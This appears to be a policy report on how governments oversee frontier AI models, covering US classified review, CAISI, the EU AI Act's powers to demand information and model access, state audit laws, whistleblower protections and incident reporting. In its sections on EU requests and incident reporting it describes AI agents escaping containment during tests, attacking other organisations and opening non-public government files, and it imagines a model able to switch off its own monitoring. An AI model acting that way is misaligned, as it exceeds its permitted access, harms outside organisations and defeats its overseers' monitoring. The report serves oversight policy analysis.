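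The assessors would be less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint them. The federation itself counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. An assessor that depends on the department for future work may hesitate to tell the NSA director that the benchmark is wrong. Even so, a second group of experts would probably catch some technical mistakes.

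The proposal would also take time and money. The federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be harder to find, since a one-week outside check would use almost a quarter of the 30-day maximum. The assessors could avoid much of this delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and examining individual results only in borderline cases.

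The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Currently, a hospital network that is refused early access has no public standard to judge the decision by. This part of the proposal looks easier to adopt, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests.

### CAISI's smaller role

The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing unreleased models for almost two years. NIST, its parent body, advises on the design of the review but has no named role in deciding whether a model is covered. CAISI may still contribute expertise informally. In July, Transformer reported that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the White House's work on voluntary standards.

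Frequent changes of leadership have weakened the centre. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when the new administration's plans for it were still unclear, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Collin Burns was removed in April 2026, which Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, has since resigned.

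In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two anonymous former officials revealed that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders would struggle to notice if political staff changed its findings.

In the same report, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what government testing was for if the biggest companies were also being encouraged to test themselves or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that CAISI can use government expertise and does not rely on developers for income, although it still needs them to provide access.

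In late June, the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which appears to be H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law. Some lawmakers wanted more than the bill's $20 million a year, but a procedural rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority.

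Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but companies could still refuse to provide their models.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats found the draft's provision overriding state AI laws too broad, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

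Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, War or State. Commerce's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. Energy already has national-security laboratories and supercomputers, and a move would give CAISI closer access to such resources. But if CAISI went to the Department of War, the government would lose its main civilian tester.

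### American testing before British testing

In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, which extended the competition over who tests models first to Britain. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

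The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also advises on the classified review. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true only if American agencies had seen the model first.

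The order may already mean that Britain gets access after the United States. It provides for US government access before release to other trusted partners, and a developer could treat UK AISI as one of those partners. But the order does not mention foreign governments, and its 30-day limit applies to American access, not to how long an ally must wait.

Testing first in the United States gives American defenders a head start, which is a legitimate aim. But it leaves the British institute, which has the better public record of finding weaknesses, less time to test. If the American review took its full 30 days and the developer kept its launch date, British testers could easily receive the model too late for their findings to affect the release.

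The administration has since withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October, which Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The report is consistent with Britain's announcement the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models. But the administration made and withdrew the request without any public rule, so it could repeat it before the next release.

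### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, a week before the reported reversal, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael; and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

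None of the four comes from NIST or the wider Commerce Department. The NSA is part of both the intelligence community, which Clayton oversees, and the department where Michael works. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that their appointments help the administration treat model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence weakens this argument somewhat, since his agency enforces consumer protection law.

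The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The group is also expected to recommend a role for the federal government and examine how companies report incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord and set dates for some of its commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House's account of the meeting did not mention the NSA's review or CAISI.

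## The European Union's powers to demand information and test models

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over documents or give access to the model itself, and can fine it for refusing, whereas the NSA's review is voluntary. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. For models already on the European market before August 2025, the powers start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, but the leading models of 2026 are all newer.

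The AI Office does most of this work for the Commission, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Five powers, from a warning to a fine

| Article of the AI Act | What triggers it | Who decides | What the Commission receives | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
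| 90: alert | Outside experts suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or think a model meets the systemic-risk criteria | A majority of the scientific panel | A warning with facts and reasons | Nothing yet, only the steps that follow |
| 91: request for information | The Commission needs to check compliance, or the panel needs information for its work | Commission | Documents and written answers | The deadline, by asking for more time |
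| 92: evaluation | The answers were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board; the Commission requests access | Access to the model, and its own test results | The choice of outside experts, and the decision itself in court |
| 93: measures | A breach, a serious concern after an evaluation, or a need to restrict the model | Commission | Repairs, binding commitments, or the model's removal from the market | The reasons, normally before the measure applies |
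| 101: fine | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access | Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The preliminary findings, then the fine in court |

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years. Most are academics, and the members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix, lead author of Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members, at least 31, to approve an alert. This stops a few worried experts from setting off an investigation on their own, but it could delay an alert in an emergency. The AI Office can also act without an alert.

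Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must supply, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion that may make the request unnecessary or help the office narrow it.

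The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether a company obeys the rules, but only after finding the written information insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* doesn't require officials to find the written information insufficient in that case, so they could go straight to testing. For either kind of evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

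As worded, *Article 93* may, oddly, make it easier for the European Commission to take a model off the market than to order a particular repair. It lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission can demand better safeguards only after it has carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect it to have considered the milder step before removing a model.

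A developer can be fined for ignoring a "request" under Article 93. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers have the procedural rights in EU market surveillance law, which normally include a chance to respond before a measure applies.

The two limits on fines are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. For a company with €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above the $1 million per violation that California can seek. A developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, but under the European Commission's *Article 101* the court may increase, reduce or cancel the fine.

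### How the Commission would test a model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation allows much deeper access than the AI Act's reference to interfaces and source code suggests. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access may include everything the developer's own employees can use.

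Two of the rules let the Commission require what voluntary testers have to negotiate. UK AISI wants companies to promise not to log its tests, whereas the Commission can order them to switch off any logging that could track its work. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for its access, which would help testers complete many runs in a short time.

The Commission may hire independent experts to run the tests. It can choose them from a standing list set up through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary public procurement. When assessing their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still consider many of the companies that already know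 how to test these models.

A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This makes it hard for a developer to delay a test by disputing who carries it out.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which may include keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest European law comes to an emergency stop for a new model. A developer might challenge the power because Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and the Commission created them in a regulation on procedure.

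Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings, and only its outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted version. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

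It is less clear who has the skills to use this access. The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, citing the German site Heise. At its meeting on 23 November, the scientific panel was still defining the scope of its first work on evaluations, whereas UK AISI has three years of practice and is well ahead.

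### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned the security of models, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The Commission would not say which companies received requests or where they were based, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

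The AI Office sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

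Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained the reason in Lisbon on 9 November. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That limits what any demand for information can achieve, because a company that searches its records under threat of a fine won't find records of events that nobody noticed.

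Virkkunen said the new questions went out on 6 November, but Bloomberg's sources said the request was made in October. The Commission had the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. That date was 87 days after the first requests and more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has used Article 91 several times but has not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine for either company.

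Any case would have to deal with the Act's exclusion for research and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing the models, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggest that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale when it escaped than for an unreleased one, such as one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

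### Five months of talks over Claude Mythos

UK AISI had tested Mythos before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. By May, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided a question about whether it had asked for the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed.

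In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The deal also needed approval from the US government, which had at first opposed sharing Mythos with other governments, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. During the talks, the US imposed restrictions on foreign access, which complicated the negotiations further.

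ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. It did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that already existed by then, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then.

The Commission could not have ordered access during most of these talks because its powers had not yet started. Even after 2 August, it attributed the result to "constructive engagement", and the model went to a cybersecurity agency, not to the office that enforces the AI Act. The episode therefore did not test Article 92.

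The European Commission explained in 2025 that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Giving a preview of a model to a few chosen partners, most of them American, may not count as placing it on that market. In that case, the developer could argue that the Commission had no right to inspect the model, even though it could find flaws in software that European hospitals and banks use.

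### Legal compulsion and voluntary access

The Commission can compel companies to provide more than they share voluntarily, at least on paper. It can demand model weights, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed among the things they shared with British and American testers. It can require a company to explain past incidents, which a testing agreement may not cover. It can also question companies that would never have volunteered. Meta, for example, refused to sign the Code of Practice but still has to answer a request under Article 91.

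Voluntary access has so far come much earlier. UK AISI published its results on Mythos about five months before ENISA had a version to test. The notification duty means the Commission should learn that a large model exists before its launch, and it could ask about the model in a structured dialogue. But the Commission has not yet announced any use of Article 92, and the law is not settled on whether it could use that power before a model goes on sale.

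Willing developers also give help that is hard to compel, such as OpenAI's roughly weekly meetings with UK AISI in 2025. The Commission can forbid technical restrictions that seriously impede a test, but a company that resents the test could do exactly what is required without telling the testers which prompts and tools work best.

A developer that refuses the Commission access to a model it sells in Europe risks a large fine and possibly the loss of a large market. Under a voluntary agreement, testers who are refused access can only complain, which may achieve little. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, for example, reportedly after a request from the White House. A European order might not have secured access in that case either. If the US government bans the export of a model, the developer cannot comply with both the ban and a European order for access, and an American company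 would almost certainly obey the US government.

The European Union has the least leverage when a developer postpones its European release. The developer gives up some revenue, but the Commission may have to wait for both the safety report and the right to test the model. Until the release, European companies cannot use the model to repair their own systems. They can still be attacked, because a criminal elsewhere can use the model against a European network, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a server in Frankfurt as easily as one in Texas.

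## Auditors, embedded evaluators and employees as sources of evidence

A government that can't test a model itself can still learn about it from people who have been inside the company. Auditors are outsiders who check whether the company obeys the law and keeps its own promises, while evaluators test the model. Employees may know more than either, but they depend on the company for their income and have often signed confidentiality agreements.

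### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that most of it follows the laws of California and New York, but neither of those laws requires an audit.

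The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not have to approve the choice. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety.

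The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including the full text of documents that the developer redacted before publishing. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying or even note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor can read the records of a test for dangerous capabilities but probably has no right to repeat the test.

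The audit covers the one section of the Act with rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are in other sections, but the auditor may still look at how the company handles incidents, because the safety framework has to describe that.

A developer's framework might promise a biological risk test before staff use a new model widely. If the auditor finds that the company skipped the test twice, the auditor has to describe the deviation, explain the reason for it and make any recommendations for improvement. The attorney general could then sue the developer for breaking its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. But if the framework promises only an easy test and the company runs it, the auditor will report that the company complied, however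 dangerous the model is.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This description fits the company's internal controls better than it fits the model, because the auditor must assess the controls in detail but may never test the model.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for the report also get it with redactions, so the state does not automatically learn more than the public.

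The Act is slightly inconsistent on this point, because it also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The legislature presumably expected officials to obtain some of these reports, perhaps through an investigation. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so it should still exist if a court orders its release.

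### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an AI developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations. According to the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation, and must consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The organisations may charge market rates.

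The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register first. Auditors have to describe their services and methods but don't have to pass a test, and the state says publicly that it does not endorse them. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

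California will learn very little about models from these laws, though it will learn a good deal about auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor gives its report to the company it audited and has no general duty to send the state a copy. The organisations designated under SB 813 report to the agency and the legislature each year, but on their own methods, funding and governance.

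AB 1405 is stricter than the Illinois law in one respect, because it requires the audit report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. A reader of a favourable report could then see whether the auditor had looked at everything in scope or only at what the company chose to show.

Under an early draft of SB 813, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have encouraged developers to volunteer for audits, but it would also have made a lenient auditor very valuable to them. In the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

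### European evaluators and the White House Accord

The EU Code of Practice calls for independent external evaluators to test a signatory's model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, which makes this the most direct of these routes from an outside tester to a regulator.

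Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the arrangement.

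The external auditor reports to the directors, and the Accord does not require anyone to pass the findings to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet and set standards themselves. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

| Arrangement | Is the outside check required? | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | What they check | Who receives the findings |
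|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Developer; redacted copy to the state and the public |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Risks of an AI system | Mainly the developer |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Developer | Controls needed to comply with state law | Developer |
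| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | The model's systemic risks | AI Office |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Developer | Whether the company's controls work | Committee of the developer's board |

On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date, CNA reported. An auditor hired on time could start work a month before the standards exist, and would then have to choose its own criteria or use whatever the company already had.

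### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic also promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. An evaluator who stays for months could follow a model through training and internal deployment, the period the filing rules cover worst. The evaluator could also notice problems that nobody wrote down, which an auditor reading selected documents a year later would miss.

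How much a government learns from embedded evaluators depends on their contracts. To check a company's claims about its internal models, evaluators would have to see monitoring logs and failed tests as well as finished reports, and run some tests of their own. They also need some job security, because they may hesitate to raise awkward questions if the developer can end their placement without giving a reason.

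Freedom to publish is a harder issue, because an embedded evaluator will see trade secrets and possibly methods that criminals could use. A company can reasonably ask to check a draft for these. But if it can also remove criticism, readers can't tell whether a mild report describes a safe company. METR's published report on the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers will accept at least some public scrutiny from outsiders.

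California and Illinois require the developer, not the evaluator, to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also lets members of the public report incidents, so an embedded evaluator could report one if its confidentiality agreement allowed it. But an evaluator who does so may have less protection than the developer's own employees, because the state whistleblower protections for frontier AI cover employees and an embedded evaluator usually works for someone else. AB 1405 does protect auditors' staff, but only when they report misconduct by their own firm.

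A company could drop these promises because they are not legal duties. They partly overlap with the Accord, which accepts either an auditor or an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps use their embedded evaluators to meet the Accord's 31 December deadline.

### Objections to private audits

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The bans on fees that depend on the result do not remove that incentive, and the Illinois law does not require companies to change auditors periodically. Its penalties also apply only to developers, so an auditor that signs a careless report may damage its reputation but cannot be fined under the Act.

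California's rules deal with some of the other conflicts. Auditors may not assess their own work, and people who had a significant role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at the company as soon as the report was finished.

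There is good experimental evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Auditors hired and paid by AI developers have very similar incentives, but their findings are harder to check because no instrument measures AI risk the way one can measure pollution.

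Illinois could adopt much of that system by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on large developers. The Act already charges these developers a share of the cost of administering it. The state would then need staff who could judge auditors' competence.

Competent auditors are scarce, and every rule on independence makes them harder to find. The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for a developer recently or hope to work for one. A strict ban on such links could leave the job to large accounting firms that know how to audit but have never tested a model. California's law makes it easier for those firms to qualify by treating licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting the main independence requirements. They still have to follow professional standards on competence, which in practice may require them to hire specialists.

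The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its witness argued that AI auditing has no objective standards yet, so a register of AI auditors would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing. The head of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

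The Chamber is right about the standards, and the comparison with accounting supports its case, because financial auditors have detailed rules for deciding what counts as profit or debt. But it doesn't follow that states should wait. Auditors could start by checking facts, such as whether a promised test took place, and leave harder judgements about acceptable risk until better standards exist. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which could help produce those standards.

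A June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have gone further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have had a new state commission write standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the legal requirements. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the advanced standards. Even so, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum expects the two California laws to lead to audit requirements (MLex, 2026).

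A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A new version of a model can appear within about three months, as with OpenAI's Astra models, so one audit might have to cover four generations. The audit can show whether a company's procedures are reliable, but not whether a model due for release the following week is safe.

### Dangers that are legal

Employees can act much faster than auditors because they may see a problem on the day it happens. But most whistleblower laws protect only people who report that their employer has broken the law. California's general law, for instance, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

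Much AI risk falls outside that description. For example, an engineer might discover that an internal model can switch off its own monitoring, and managers who know this might decide to keep using the model until a repair is ready. This could be extremely dangerous, but no statute forbids a company from running such a model on its own computers, so an engineer who tells an official may have nothing illegal to report.

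In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

Unlike some general whistleblower laws, New York's protects an employee who reasonably believes that even a lawful practice poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". But California's new law for frontier developers affects more AI employees, because many of them work in that state.

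SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. Illinois adopted nearly the same wording. In the example above, no law forbade the danger, but the engineer could still report it. If the company had promised in its framework to monitor its models, the engineer could also report a violation of the Act.

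SB 53's frontier-specific whistleblower protection still has two large limits. It uses the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, so a danger that might shut down one hospital could fall outside it. It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes safety researchers but may not include a programmer who happens to see that the monitoring is off. Illinois partly closes this gap by amending its general whistleblower law, which now prohibits retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the Act.

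### Reporting channels and confidentiality agreements

An employee in California can take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

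Anonymity may not protect people on a small team. If eight people knew about a failed test, the company can probably guess who reported it. Protection against retaliation is therefore more important than a technically secure reporting form. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

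Illinois has the same kind of internal channel and also lets covered employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline. The Act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but this seems to be a drafting mistake, because the whistleblower rules are in Section 20 and Section 30 doesn't provide for any reports. Other exemptions may protect the documents, but employees who are nervous about reporting would probably feel safer if the reference were correct.

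The European AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, remain anonymous and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, and it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. Because the Act imposes a general duty to reduce systemic risk, neglecting a serious danger may itself be a breach. These protections are much less certain to help an employee in San Francisco with an American contract.

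In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with members of both parties, would apply nationwide. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let a foreign power obtain the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports of such a danger would be protected even if the company had broken no law, and the danger would not have to meet California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and a confidentiality agreement could not waive these rights.

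Existing federal law gives employees only limited protection when they disclose confidential information. Someone who gives a trade secret to an official in confidence is immune from a trade-secrets claim if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law might not qualify. SB 53 and the Illinois law override agreements that would stop covered employees from making a protected report, but neither gives those employees a right to share the same documents with a journalist.

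Confidentiality agreements became a public issue in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, gave up the right to his shares so that he could speak freely. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back such shares from anyone. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

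Another case shows why the burden of proof matters. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said one reason was a memo he had sent to the board about weak protection against foreign theft. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. Outsiders could not easily establish who was right, and a court would face the same difficulty.

Some employee evidence has reached legislators directly. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, security flaws would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A test of the models' abilities would not have revealed such flaws. But he testified after leaving the company, and senators had no independent way to check his claim at the hearing.

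From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. This should provide better figures on how often employees use the new channels, but the totals will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the companies are well run, that concerns were resolved internally, or that staff were afraid to report them.

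## Reporting incidents to governments

Employees can choose whether to report a danger, but the law requires frontier developers to report certain incidents. An incident is something a model has done, usually without anyone planning it, so it can reveal a danger that no tester thought to look for. It also shows how well the developer's controls worked. A test can measure whether a model is able to break into a website, but an incident report can show that it did so during an ordinary research task and that nobody noticed for almost eight weeks.

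Incidents often happen before a model is released, because developers give unfinished models tools and internet access during training and testing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI described the model as an experimental internal one not intended for public release. It lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. No transparency report would have covered the model, so governments might never have heard of it without the incident.

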